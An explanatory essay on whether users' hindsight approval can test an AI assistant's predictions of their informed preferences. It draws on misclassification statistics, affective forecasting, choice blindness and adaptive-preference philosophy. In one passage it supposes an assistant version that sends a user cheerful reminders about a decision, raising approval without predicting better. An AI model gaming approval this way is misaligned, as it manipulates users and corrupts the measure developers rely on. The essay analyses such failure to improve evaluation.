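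Let *s* be the share of users the model is right about, and *f* the false-endorsement rate, meaning the share who approve among those it is wrong about. Approvals come from both groups:

0.82 = 0.90 × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)

Solving for *s* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

*s* = (0.82 − *f*) / (0.90 − *f*)

If *f* is 0.7, the model is right about 60% of users, as in the example of 100 people. If *f* is 0.6, it is right about 73%, and if *f* is 0.8, only 20%. A company that knows only that *f* is between 0.6 and 0.8 can't tell whether its model is right about most users.

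Surveying more users wouldn't narrow the range from 20% to 73%, because that range comes from not knowing *f*. A larger survey reduces only the sampling error. If the company knew that *f* was exactly 0.7, a survey of 1,000 users would give an estimate of 60%, plus or minus about 12 percentage points, and a survey of 100,000 would reduce the margin to about one point. *Checking individuals and sampling populations with imperfect tests* (2020) treats uncertainty about a test's error rates as a systematic error because a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

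The correction also becomes very sensitive to small changes in the approval rate when *f* is close to 0.90. When *f* is 0.8, a one-point change in the approval rate changes the corrected estimate by ten points. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that if positive results are equally common among true cases and non-cases, the test gives no information about how many true cases there are.

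For example, in a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. After correction, the estimate fell to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty arose because the false-positive rate came from a validation study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive.

The approval rate does rule out some values of *f*. If 90% of people approved when the model was right and more than 82% approved when it was wrong, the overall rate would be above 82%. So *f* is at most 0.82 if the 90% is correct, but that figure is also an assumption, and *s* depends on it. With *f* at 0.7, *s* would be 48% if 95% of the people the model got right approved, and 80% if 85% did.

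Comparing two versions of an assistant is easier than judging one alone. If a new version raises approval from 82% to 85% and the error rates stay the same, the model is now right about more people. The size of the improvement is still uncertain, since it is 10 percentage points if *f* is 0.6 and 30 if *f* is 0.8. The error rates may also change. A version that sent Lena cheerful reminders of how well the move had gone could raise *f*, and therefore approval, without predicting her preferences any better.

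AI researchers already use this correction when one AI model grades another's answers, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. They estimate the grader's error rates from a sample of answers whose correct grades they know, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes taking those grades from human annotators. Lena's developers can't treat human verdicts as correct grades, because a human verdict is the fallible test they are trying to calibrate.

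### The life Lena didn't lead

One reason to expect a high *f* is that Lena lives only one of the two lives. Before she decides, there are four possibilities:

| If she goes | If she stays |
|---|---|
| Glad | Regretful |
| Glad | Glad |
| Regretful | Glad |
| Regretful | Regretful |

Because Lena is glad abroad, we can rule out the bottom two rows, but we can't tell which of the top two applies to her. If she would have been glad either way, her answer reflects a contented temperament or two decent options, and is very weak evidence of which option an informed Lena would have preferred. The more people who would be glad either way, the closer *f* gets to the approval rate for people the model was right about.

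Yudkowsky calls the situation in the bottom row "muddle". His example is someone who doesn't want a banana if they get one, and complains indignantly if they don't. Such a person's regret is uninformative because they would regret either outcome, just as gladness is uninformative in someone who would be happy anywhere. Regret can also mislead when both lives are hard. Lena might be lonely abroad and wish she had stayed, even though staying would have meant two worse years in a job she had come to hate.

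Asking her to compare the two lives wouldn't solve this, because she would have to predict how the life at home would have gone.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) turns later endorsement into a formal requirement on AI systems, and its formula has the same limit. *D*(*τ*; *θ*) must stay below some threshold, where *τ* is the actual course of events, *θ* is the person's preferences at the end of it, and *D* measures how dissatisfied they are with those events when they look back. The formula includes no other course of events, so if Lena would have been content at home as well, both lives could meet the requirement, however strongly her idealized preferences favoured one of them. The requirement may be enough for avoiding outcomes that people end up rejecting, but not for checking a prediction about which option someone would choose. *Constructive Alignment* also leaves open how to measure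 *D*.

### The missing link between informed wants and actual approval

Even if Lena could live both lives, her reaction would test the model only if we assumed that the actual Lena would approve of what an informed Lena would want for her, and she might not.

Railton expects that what someone's informed self would want for them will correlate well with what lets them feel well, physically and psychologically, and he treats this connection as an empirical matter. He argues from evolution that if people had been no more likely to feel good when their essential interests were met than when they were not, the species would have been unlikely to last long. He says this argument has the same "breezy plausibility" as the argument that human eyes should be able to detect predators and prey. He also notes that most human evolution took place in circumstances quite unlike the present.

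The argument works best for food, rest and company. It gives much less reason to think that people can feel whether they chose the right one of two careers in two countries, which is the kind of judgment a hindsight check on Lena's model needs. The check works only if people are more likely to approve of an outcome when their idealized preferences favoured it than when they didn't. To do the calculation, developers also need to know how much more likely. The figures of 0.9 and 0.7 put numbers on this assumption, but they don't come from any full-information account.

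The assumption could be false for some kinds of choice. Suppose the model predicts that an informed Lena would stay, because she would know how badly her father is coping and would want to look after him. Lena stays, but two years of hospital visits leave her exhausted, and she says she wishes she had gone. The model may still have been right, because an informed Lena might want to look after her father even knowing how miserable it would make her. For choices like this, perhaps only 50% of people approve when the model is right, and 80% approve when it is wrong, because the easier life is more pleasant. Approval would then *lower* the probability that the model is right, from 0.6 to about 0.48.

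Edwards and colleagues point out that their correction still works for a test that is worse than chance, as long as its error rates are known. Developers who knew that approval counted against their model in cases like this could interpret it that way. But they may not know which kind of case they have. Someone attached to the model can treat every approval as confirmation and explain every regret by saying that people often dislike what they would want on reflection. So developers would have to decide in advance what approval rates they expect in each kind of case, just as they have to decide what "informed" means.

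They could avoid the assumption by training the assistant to predict Lena's actual approval instead. Her later approval or regret would then test its predictions directly, but those predictions would no longer be about her idealized preferences.

### What would let anyone estimate false endorsement

To estimate *f*, developers need to find people they know the model was wrong about and count how many approve anyway. But they can't easily know the model was wrong unless they already have a better check than approval.

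One approach is to plant errors and see whether people object, as Wu (2026) did with minor choices in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better AI response in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the study then presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify their choice. They didn't point out the switch in 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a passable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate".

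This doesn't mean that *f* is 0.91. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant said that the response wasn't the one they had chosen, so someone who merely criticised it counted as not noticing. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap afterwards. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues that many people notice such swaps, whether or not they report them. The detection rate also varies between tasks. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of 264 manipulated answers, compared with 9% in Wu's experiment. All these people were judging something they had seen shortly before, with little at stake.

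*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) used a design closer to Lena's case, in which people rated fictitious AI predictions. People were more likely to see the predictions as valid and personalized when they were positive. This is evidence that people can approve of a model that knows nothing about them, but they were approving of a description and hadn't lived with the results of following it. An assistant could deliberately give some users bad restaurant recommendations and count how many say they enjoyed the meal, but it would be unethical to send people abroad on advice it knew to be wrong.

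Without randomly varying what people are offered, developers could still give many people the kind of briefing Lena received and ask them about the decision both before and after it. Suppose 200 people say after the briefing that they would have chosen differently, and 140 of them had approved at first, so *f* is 0.7. With only 200 such people, the estimate of *s* would still have a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction, however many other users the company surveyed.

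The answer people give after being briefed is also an imperfect reference, because they have still lived only one life. Habibzadeh shows how to calibrate a test against an imperfect one, but the method requires knowing how often the reference test is wrong. If that is unknown, *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that researchers can still calculate a range for the error rates.

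When there is no trusted reference, a statistical alternative is to use repeated tests. According to *Posterior-based proposals for speeding up Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019), if the test's error rates are also unknown, inference requires at least two independent results for each individual. Asking Lena again in her third year would not provide a second independent result. If she is glad in her second year because she has forgotten what she gave up, she will probably still have forgotten it a year later. Her brother's opinion might be more independent, unless it is based on what she has told him over the phone.

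Whichever method they use, developers will find it easiest to identify errors in simple cases, where *f* may be much lower because people generally notice obvious mistakes. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which ordinary medical tests had different error rates in different populations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that if the important cases are also the hard ones, error rates from a conveniently chosen sample will make the correction wrong. Suppose a company found that only 10% of users approved of a hotel booking when the model had misjudged them, and then applied that rate to people who had moved abroad. If 82% of those people approved of the move, the company would conclude that its model was right about 90% of them. But if 70% of people approved of moving abroad when the model had misjudged them, the model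 would be right about only 60%.

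## Errors in forecasting and remembering feelings

How often people approve of a choice that the model got wrong depends partly on how their feelings and memories change before they are asked. Psychologists study this by having people predict how an event will make them feel (*affective forecasting*) and comparing the predictions with later reports. Lena made such forecasts before she left, when she wrote to a friend that she would be lonely for years and would never stop feeling guilty about her father. An assistant that built its model from her messages and accepted her forecasts would copy any mistakes in them.

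People are good at predicting whether an event will feel good or bad, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*. But they often overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last, which psychologists call the *impact bias*. One cause, according to Wilson and Gilbert (2005), is *focalism*, overestimating how much we will think about an event and underestimating how much everything else will affect us. Football fans who imagine their team winning forget that they will also have deadlines at work. When Lena imagines evenings without her friends, she leaves out her new colleagues, the language class and the broken boiler.

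*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) describes several other causes. A phrase such as "moving abroad" covers many different experiences, and people tend to picture one of them and forget that they might get another. They may start from how they would feel on the first day and adjust too little for the passage of time. They also exaggerate on purpose, to brace themselves for bad news or to push themselves into doing something. If Lena wanted to be talked out of going and so told her friend that she would be lonely for years, she wasn't making a sincere forecast.

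### The 1998 experiments

Gilbert and colleagues were most interested in a sixth cause. After a disappointment, people find excuses, discover merits in what they have and decide they never much wanted what they didn't get. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits the *psychological immune system* and call failing to allow for them in a forecast *immune neglect*. Since these habits ease bad feelings, immune neglect should make people overestimate how long they will be miserable but not how long they will be happy.

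Three of their six studies compared predicted with reported happiness in everyday life, on a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy):

| Situation | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| About two months after a breakup | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Up to five years after a failed bid for tenure (a permanent university post) | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| A month after their candidate lost an election | 4.07 | 5.33 |
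| About six months into a new relationship | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Up to five years after winning tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |

In the breakup study, 194 students who had never been through a breakup predicted how they would feel after one, and 36 students with a recent breakup reported how they felt. The second group was about as happy as the first group already was (5.27). The tenure figures are less reliable, because only seven of the unsuccessful candidates had been denied tenure in the previous five years. Predictions for the five years after that were roughly accurate. Across the three studies, the average correlation measuring the error was about 0.4 for bad events and at most 0.12 for good ones.

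The first two studies compared different people, and students who would take a breakup badly may be the ones who avoid one. The election study followed the same 25 Texan voters from before the 1994 election for governor until a month after it. Those who had voted against the winner, George Bush, were happier than they had predicted. Before the election they had rated him 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor and expected to give him the same rating if he won, but a month after his victory they gave him 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so his performance as governor could not explain the higher rating.

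The change in the voters' opinion of Bush is a bigger problem for later endorsement than the recovery in their mood. Lena could similarly come to think better of her new city because she is stuck with it, and an observer couldn't distinguish this from her learning that it is a good place to live.

Gilbert and colleagues then tried to isolate the recovery in the laboratory. They told students that they belonged to the most mundane of three personality types, and that either a computer program or two experienced clinicians had made the classification. Among students with a high opinion of themselves, those classified by the computer rated their happiness 5.31 out of 7 a few minutes later, compared with 3.80 for those classified by the clinicians. A computer's classification is easier to dismiss, but students who only predicted their reaction did not expect to feel better if the classification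 came from a computer. In a similar experiment, readers of a story about a baby's death were less upset when they could blame the parents and the babysitter, and people who only predicted their reaction again didn't foresee the difference. Both results are only just strong enough to count as evidence. Only five confident students in the first experiment were classified by the clinicians, and only 29 people read the full story in the second.

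### How much of the error comes from the question

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and artifact* that the usual procedure exaggerates the impact bias. Researchers ask people to imagine an event and then predict how happy they will be "in general". Having just imagined the event, people may think the question is about how they will feel *about it*. Later, the researchers ask how happy they are in general and don't mention the event. People who misread the first question would then be predicting their feelings about the event but reporting their general happiness.

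Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 American students before and after the 2008 presidential election. Supporters of John McCain predicted they would feel very little happiness if Barack Obama won, whether they were asked a general question about their happiness or a specific one about his victory. A few days after Obama won, those asked the general question were much happier than they had predicted, while those asked the specific one were about as unhappy as they had predicted. Across both candidates' supporters, the correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 with the specific question and 0.30 with the general one. In a follow-up with other students, at least three quarters of those who answered the general forecasting question said they thought it was about the election.

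In a second experiment, meant to clear up the misunderstanding, some students predicted first how they would feel about a disappointing exam grade and then how they would feel in general. Asking both questions made the difference obvious. Among students who got a lower grade than they expected, the average error in the general forecast was 0.63 points on a nine-point scale for those who answered both questions and 1.94 points for those who answered only the general one. The wording therefore accounted for about two thirds of the error here, but students who answered both questions still overestimated how much a bad grade would affect their general mood.

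Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies in a meta-analysis. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert objected that the meta-analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others and pooled conditions that should have opposite effects. The table shows the meta-analysis's effect sizes (0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large) and Wilson and Gilbert's figures for the two conditions they recalculated.

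| Question about actual feelings | Levine and colleagues | Wilson and Gilbert |
|---|---|---|
| General, after a delay | 0.80 | |
| General, immediately | 0.16 | |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without the disputed studies |

The two sides disagree less than these exchanges suggest. Both accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness, partly because of focalism and unexpected recovery. They disagree about whether people also overestimate how strongly they will feel about the event when they think about it, and only seven studies in each of the two disputed conditions address this. Doré and colleagues (2016) provide some evidence for Levine's side. In their ten-year study of Americans' memories of the September 11 attacks, people's predictions of how they would feel about the attacks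 were highly accurate over periods of up to seven years. But a misunderstood question can't easily explain the personality experiment, because forecasters in both groups answered the same question and only the source of the bad news varied.

The dispute matters for Lena because a developer also has to choose how to word a question. Two to seven days after getting their disappointing grades, the students who had answered both questions beforehand rated their general happiness 6.03 out of 9 and, on the same day, their happiness about the grade 4.04. A developer who asked Lena "how are things these days?" and counted a cheerful answer as approval would therefore record approval too often, because most people are fairly cheerful whatever they think of one past decision.

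A question about the move avoids this, but it also makes Lena think about the move. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people recorded their moods in electronic diaries before and after September 11, 2001. A few months after the attacks, their everyday moods were the same as before, yet they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when asked about the attacks. Lena might likewise feel sharp regret whenever someone mentions the move but hardly think about it otherwise. The specific question would detect real regret, but it would not show how much of her life it takes up. The developers need both answers, and they shouldn't average them.

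Even a short delay can change how people report their feelings. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine and colleagues had people read a newspaper article about a child's death and rate how bad they felt. The average rating was 4.33 out of 9 immediately afterwards, 3.41 after two questions about how well written and absorbing the article was, and 2.93 after a neutral two-minute video. People who had read only a summary predicted 4.92. If two minutes can change a report this much, developers can't compare one user's answer on the evening of a setback with another's the next morning.

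### People like what they can't change

People can mispredict their feelings, which is a good reason to ask Lena afterwards. She expected to be lonely for years. If she was lonely for only two months, her later report corrects an important mistake. An informed Lena would have known how quickly she would recover, so the model of her preferences should have accounted for it.

But the same recovery makes her later approval less trustworthy. Suppose an informed Lena would have stayed at home. The actual Lena goes, has a bad autumn, and by spring has decided she had outgrown her old friends. If she had stayed, by spring she might have decided that ambitious people are tiresome. Either way, she would sincerely say she was glad. Her recovery is a reason to fear either life less, but it doesn't favour one unless she would recover better in it. Recovery therefore makes people approve too often, especially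 those who are good at making the best of things.

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested whether people like a choice more when they can't change it. They taught Harvard students to take and print photographs, and each student made two prints and gave one up. Some students could swap prints over the next few days, while others couldn't because the experimenter was about to post the rejected print to England. Students who couldn't swap preferred their chosen print more strongly than those who could. The difference remained about a week later, when nobody could swap any more, although by then it was only marginally significant. Other students, who only predicted their reactions, didn't expect the chance to swap to affect how much they liked their print.

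This experiment had a flaw, since students who knew their choice was final might have chosen more carefully. In a second experiment, Gilbert and Ebert let people choose between two art posters and told them only afterwards whether they could exchange the one they picked. Fifteen minutes later, people ranked their poster higher than before if the choice was final, but not if they could exchange it. When Gilbert and Ebert described the two versions of this study to 89 other students, about two thirds said they would rather be in the version that allowed exchanges, which left people less satisfied.

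The samples were small (25 people reported their feelings about their photographs, and 29 about their posters), and the main results were again only just significant. Later work mostly agrees with them. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review, concludes that reversible decisions leave people less satisfied and more regretful than irreversible ones. *Reversible decisions* (2013) suggests that this is because people more readily think of the good points of what they chose and the bad points of what they rejected after a final choice, while the reverse happens when they can still switch. *Keeping one's options open* also found more regret after reversible choices, and linked it to the load that an open decision puts on working memory. Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020), in *Reversibility*, found the loss of satisfaction in decisions based on quality, but question whether it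 occurs in every kind of decision.

A hindsight check should record how easily each person could have gone back. If Lena sold her flat and resigned, she has a strong motive to like the new city. If her old employer is holding her job open for two years, she may keep comparing the two lives and notice more faults in the new one. A developer who compared users in these two situations might conclude that the model predicted the first group's preferences better, when those users were more satisfied because they could not easily go back.

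Approval from people who can still go back is probably less inflated, but an open option may also produce regret in people for whom the model was right. Gilbert and Ebert couldn't determine which effect would be larger, because they had no independent way of knowing which print a fully informed student would have kept. Lena's decision about the option is more informative than her mood while she has it. If her old job is still open and she lets the offer lapse after properly considering both jobs, she has made the choice again with two years' more knowledge of one of them, although inertia may also explain why she stayed.

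### Remembering two years

When Lena says how the two years have been, she relies on memory, which isn't a sum of how she felt each day. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this for 60 seconds and then kept the hand in for 30 seconds more while the water warmed slightly. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. Psychologists explain this with the *peak-end rule*, under which people judge an episode largely by its most intense moment and its last moments. They call the tendency to ignore its length *duration neglect*.

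The rule can bias approval in either direction. Lena may approve too readily if her second year ended with a promotion, or regret too much if it ended with a quarrel at work. Over many users, some of these errors will cancel out, so the main effect on a company's approval rate is noise, unless the company chooses when to ask. The rate will be too high if its assistant asks just after good news, and too low if it asks only when a user complains. Asking at dates fixed in advance prevents both problems. The evidence also comes mostly from episodes lasting minutes or hours, such as holding a hand in cold water, and may not apply to how people remember two years in a foreign country.

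Levine and colleagues cite Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein, who argued that duration neglect comes partly from how people understand the question. Someone who is asked "how was it?" may reasonably describe the typical quality of the experience, which doesn't depend on how long it lasted. People paid more attention to duration when the context made clear that it mattered. So developers could ask Lena roughly how many months she would describe as good, as well as how the time was overall.

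The alternative is to ask people how they feel at the time. Derrick Wirtz and colleagues did this in a 2003 study of students on spring break, who recorded their feelings during the holiday and recalled them later. The students remembered stronger feelings than they had recorded, and their memories predicted better than the records whether they wanted to repeat the holiday. This is a problem for the hindsight check, because Lena's memory will probably determine what she says and does next, while the daily record is closer to what happened to her. But the record can't simply replace her verdict. She might endorse two hard years because she learned a lot, and a daily average of her moods would miss that. A sensible compromise is to let her read a random selection of her entries before she answers.

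People may also feel more strongly about events they anticipate than about events they remember, which is what an influential 2007 study by Leaf Van Boven and Laurence Ashworth found. According to FORRT's *Looking forward, looking back*, a 2025 replication by Chin and Feldman succeeded for menstruation but only partly for Thanksgiving and vacations. If the difference is real, both joy and regret will sound milder in retrospect than they did in the forecasts, so a mild answer from Lena doesn't show that the decision mattered little to her.

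### Liking what one has chosen

Choosing may change preferences by itself, even before anything bad has happened. Jack Brehm published the first well-known evidence in 1956. He asked women to rate household products such as a toaster and a portable radio, let them choose one of two as a gift, and then asked them to rate the products again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one, especially when the two had first been rated similarly. Psychologists usually explained this as *dissonance reduction*, in which people are uncomfortable with the good points of what they gave up and so persuade themselves to discount them.

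More than 50 years later, M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings could spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6.5 for the toaster and 5.5 for the radio, but she rates them a little carelessly and gives both a 6. She then chooses the toaster because she likes it more. Her second ratings are likely to be closer to the truth, say 6.5 and 5.5. Choosing the toaster appears to have made her like it more, but her choice revealed a difference that her first ratings had missed.

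A second group can control for this by rating everything twice and choosing only afterwards. Their choice can't have affected either rating, so any spread in their ratings comes from the statistical problem alone. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* made this kind of comparison with vacation destinations. The ratings of 24 people spread significantly more when they chose after the first rating and before the second than when they chose after both, which suggests that choosing does change preferences somewhat. The change was related to how well people remembered their choices.

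*I Choose, Therefore I Like* avoided the problem in another way, by making the choice carry no information. In one experiment, 22 people chose blindly between two faces they had rated equally. They then learned that their choices had been random, but still rated the chosen faces higher than before. The ratings of the rejected faces didn't change significantly.

Chen and Risen's criticism partly supports the hindsight check. If Lena rated the two lives equally before she left and now clearly prefers the one abroad, some of the difference may reflect a preference she always had but that her first answer measured badly. The later experiments suggest that the act of choosing may also have caused some of it, which would make people approve too often. This effect is strongest in difficult choices between close options, and Lena was unable to decide. It may be weaker if the assistant accepts the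 job for her. In the vacation study, people lowered their ratings more for destinations they had rejected themselves than for those a computer had rejected for them, but that comparison doesn't rule out the statistical problem.

Nobody knows how much of the effect would remain after two years. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an early experiment by Elaine Walster in which people chose between jobs. Their ratings showed no change immediately afterwards. After four minutes they liked the chosen job less, which Walster attributed to regret. After 15 minutes they liked it more, and after 90 minutes the change had gone. A later study using books found a steady effect from immediately after the choice to half an hour later. Few experiments have followed people for weeks or months, so the best reason to expect inflated approval after two years is Lena's recovery from a choice she can't undo,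 rather than the act of choosing.

Wu's participants usually accepted AI responses as their own choices when they had in fact rejected them. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and other experimenters have produced it by secretly switching photographs of faces. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2012) examines what people prefer afterwards, using faces, risky choices and political opinions. With faces, people who had accepted the switch became more likely to choose the face they had originally turned down. Believing that they had chosen it seems to have been enough to make them like it more.

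Choice blindness is unlikely to affect Lena's approval of the outcome directly, because she will notice which country she lives in. It is a greater threat to her approval of the decision and of the assistant's influence. Two years later, she may remember the move as her own idea, and remember being keen when she was hesitating. Asking "why did you choose to go?" encourages this, because the question already states the choice and she only has to give reasons. It would be better to ask her first what she remembers wanting, then show her what she wrote in the week she signed the contract, and then ask what she thinks of the decision. The record has to be complete and her own, since a false one would mislead her just as the switched photograph misleads participants in choice blindness experiments.

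Reminding her may do harm, however. Gilbert and colleagues suspect that the psychological immune system works best when people don't notice it, and that it may stop working when they examine it. They imagine a man who has convinced himself that he never loved his former wife, until a friend mentions the 47 love sonnets he wrote her. If Lena has made peace with leaving by forgetting how much she wanted to stay, showing her the old messages would get the developers a more informative answer but might leave her less happy than before they asked.

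## Preferences that adapt to what people get

Before Lena left, she told her friends that she couldn't imagine living far from them. Two years later, she says those friendships had run their course anyway. She may have learned something about them by living far away, or she may have stopped wanting what she could no longer have, in which case the move produced part of her approval of it. Philosophers use the term *adaptive preference* for a preference that has shifted to fit a person's options. Unlike a recovery in mood, this is a change in what someone wants, and it can last a lifetime.

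### The fox and the grapes

The term comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a hungry fox sees ripe grapes on a high trellis, can't reach them and declares them too green to eat. Elster asked what utilitarians, who judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants, should say about this. By their measure, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his preferences are a poor justification for keeping them from him. A developer who cites Lena's gladness as proof that she preferred to go has a similar problem.

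Elster had no objection to people deliberately fitting their wants to their circumstances, as the Stoics recommended. He called this character planning. If Lena decides before leaving to see her friends twice a year, and sets out to enjoy her own company more, she is planning her character. If she simply finds by spring that she never liked them much, she resembles the fox. Elster observed that adaptation tends to make people think less of the option they have lost, and to overshoot, while planning tends to make them think more of the options that remain.

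He also proposed testing a preference by seeing whether it changes when the lost option returns. It should change back if it came from adaptation but survive if it came from learning. More formally, Elster required that no one should prefer *x* to *y* with one set of options and *y* to *x* with another. Losing an option may leave a person indifferent between the two, but it shouldn't reverse their ranking.

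Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never found a principled line between adaptation and planning. Adaptation can't be wrong just because it is unconscious, since people rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy either. Colburn's own answer is *covert influence*, which explains a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. They think they want it because ice cream is nice. Someone who learns about the adverts may still want ice cream, but the adverts no longer fully explain the desire, because that person now either has another reason for it or regards it as an unwelcome craving. Likewise, the fox couldn't go on believing that the grapes were sour while knowing that he believed it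 only because they were out of reach.

### People who have learned to expect little

Amartya Sen applied the idea to lasting deprivation. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discusses a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did, even though widows were generally worse off. Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry region of southern India who had no reliable clean water and weren't angry about it, because they knew no other way to live. After they learned about alternatives through a government programme, they began to demand clean water and electricity. An AI that modelled their preferences from what they said before the programme would have concluded that they didn't much want clean water or electricity.

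Sen and Nussbaum concluded that societies should look at what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they are. This leads to a broader notion of adaptation than Elster's. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this broader notion as subjective wellbeing "higher than the objective circumstances warrant". Anyone who uses that definition needs a view about how much satisfaction a person's circumstances warrant.

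Some of these cases may not involve changed preferences. Nussbaum wrote about Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who thought abuse was painful and bad, but something women had to put up with. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, points out that Vasanti never came to prefer being abused. She hated it and was resigned to it. An interviewer who asked "are you managing?" could easily miss this, but might learn it by asking "what would you change if you could?"

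Serene Khader revised the idea in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if the person would probably give it up after scrutinising it and living in better conditions. If a preference seems to fit this description, that is a reason to talk to the person, who may be making a sensible bargain. A woman who eats last may be protecting her standing in a household she can't afford to leave. Khader openly relies on a conception of flourishing that covers only basic needs. It could help an aid worker, but it gives almost no guidance about Lena, who can flourish in either city.

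### Adaptations worth keeping

Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational. According to Breakey, Bruckner's test is whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection, however they came to have it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents hoped to get rich from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. She has long been free of them and still loves the game. Stopping her from playing would be a loss to her, even though she came to love it through coercion.

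Breakey adds that people use the word "adaptation" for several different changes. The table lists remarks Lena might make about the life she left.

| Type of change | What Lena might say | Does she still want her old life? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral disapproval of a wish | "I'd love to be back, but it would be childish." | Yes |
| Resignation | "I'd rather be at home, but what I want doesn't matter." | Yes |
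| "Hellenistic" adaptation | "I couldn't see my friends every week, so I stopped needing to." | No |
| Sour grapes | "They were never good company." | No, because of a belief she has no evidence for |
| Habitual dislike | "When I think of home, I think of the traffic." | Yes, underneath |

Breakey defends only the third, which he names after the Stoics and Epicureans. It makes people happier and requires no false beliefs. On his view, Lena's adapted preference is a good reason to respect her wish to stay abroad, but it doesn't give us any reason to think that someone who hasn't adapted should go.

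An adapted person may easily pass Bruckner's test, which is a problem for the hindsight check. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she were more obedient. If she reflects, she will side with obedience, but her wish to be obedient may itself have come from having few options. Lena's standards for judging her life may also have changed along with her preferences. Her endorsement would still give her a reason to stay where she is now, but it would be weak evidence of what an informed Lena would have wanted two years ago.

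Elizabeth Barnes worries about the opposite mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* (2016), most philosophers writing about well-being had until recently treated disability simply as reducing it. In her book *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes argues that physical disability by itself makes a life neither better nor worse, relying partly on what disabled people say about their own lives. Critics reply that these people have merely adapted.

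Lim's *Review of Elizabeth Barnes' The Minority Body* sets out Barnes's argument against dismissing disabled people's testimony about their lives. On Sen's and Nussbaum's account, a preference is suspect if it is for something worse and the person formed it because their options were limited. But everyone's body limits their options. Men can't give birth, yet nobody dismisses a man who says he is glad to be male. To accept his testimony but dismiss a disabled person's, the critic has to assume that being disabled is worse, which is the point in dispute. In her *Precis of The Minority Body*, Barnes calls the habit of dismissing such testimony a testimonial injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for giving people's word too little credit because of prejudice. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, agrees that neither of the usual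 accounts of adaptive preferences supports blanket doubt about disabled people's judgments of their own lives.

Barnes's argument seems right, but it still allows us to find that a particular person has adapted, as long as the evidence isn't the observer's opinion of that person's life. Developers who think a daughter should stay near her father can't discount Lena's approval for that reason.

### What people with disabilities report

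In 1999, the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger described a "disability paradox". They interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54.3% of those with moderate or serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent, although outsiders tend to think such lives undesirable. The interviews didn't establish how they would have rated their lives without a disability.

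Locked-in syndrome is a more extreme case, leaving people conscious but almost completely paralysed. Many communicate only by moving their eyes. In 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of members of a French locked-in syndrome association. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* summarises the results for 65 respondents, of whom 72% said they were happy and 7% wished for euthanasia. Yet only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 58% would not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped. A developer who asked only about happiness would have missed these last two findings.

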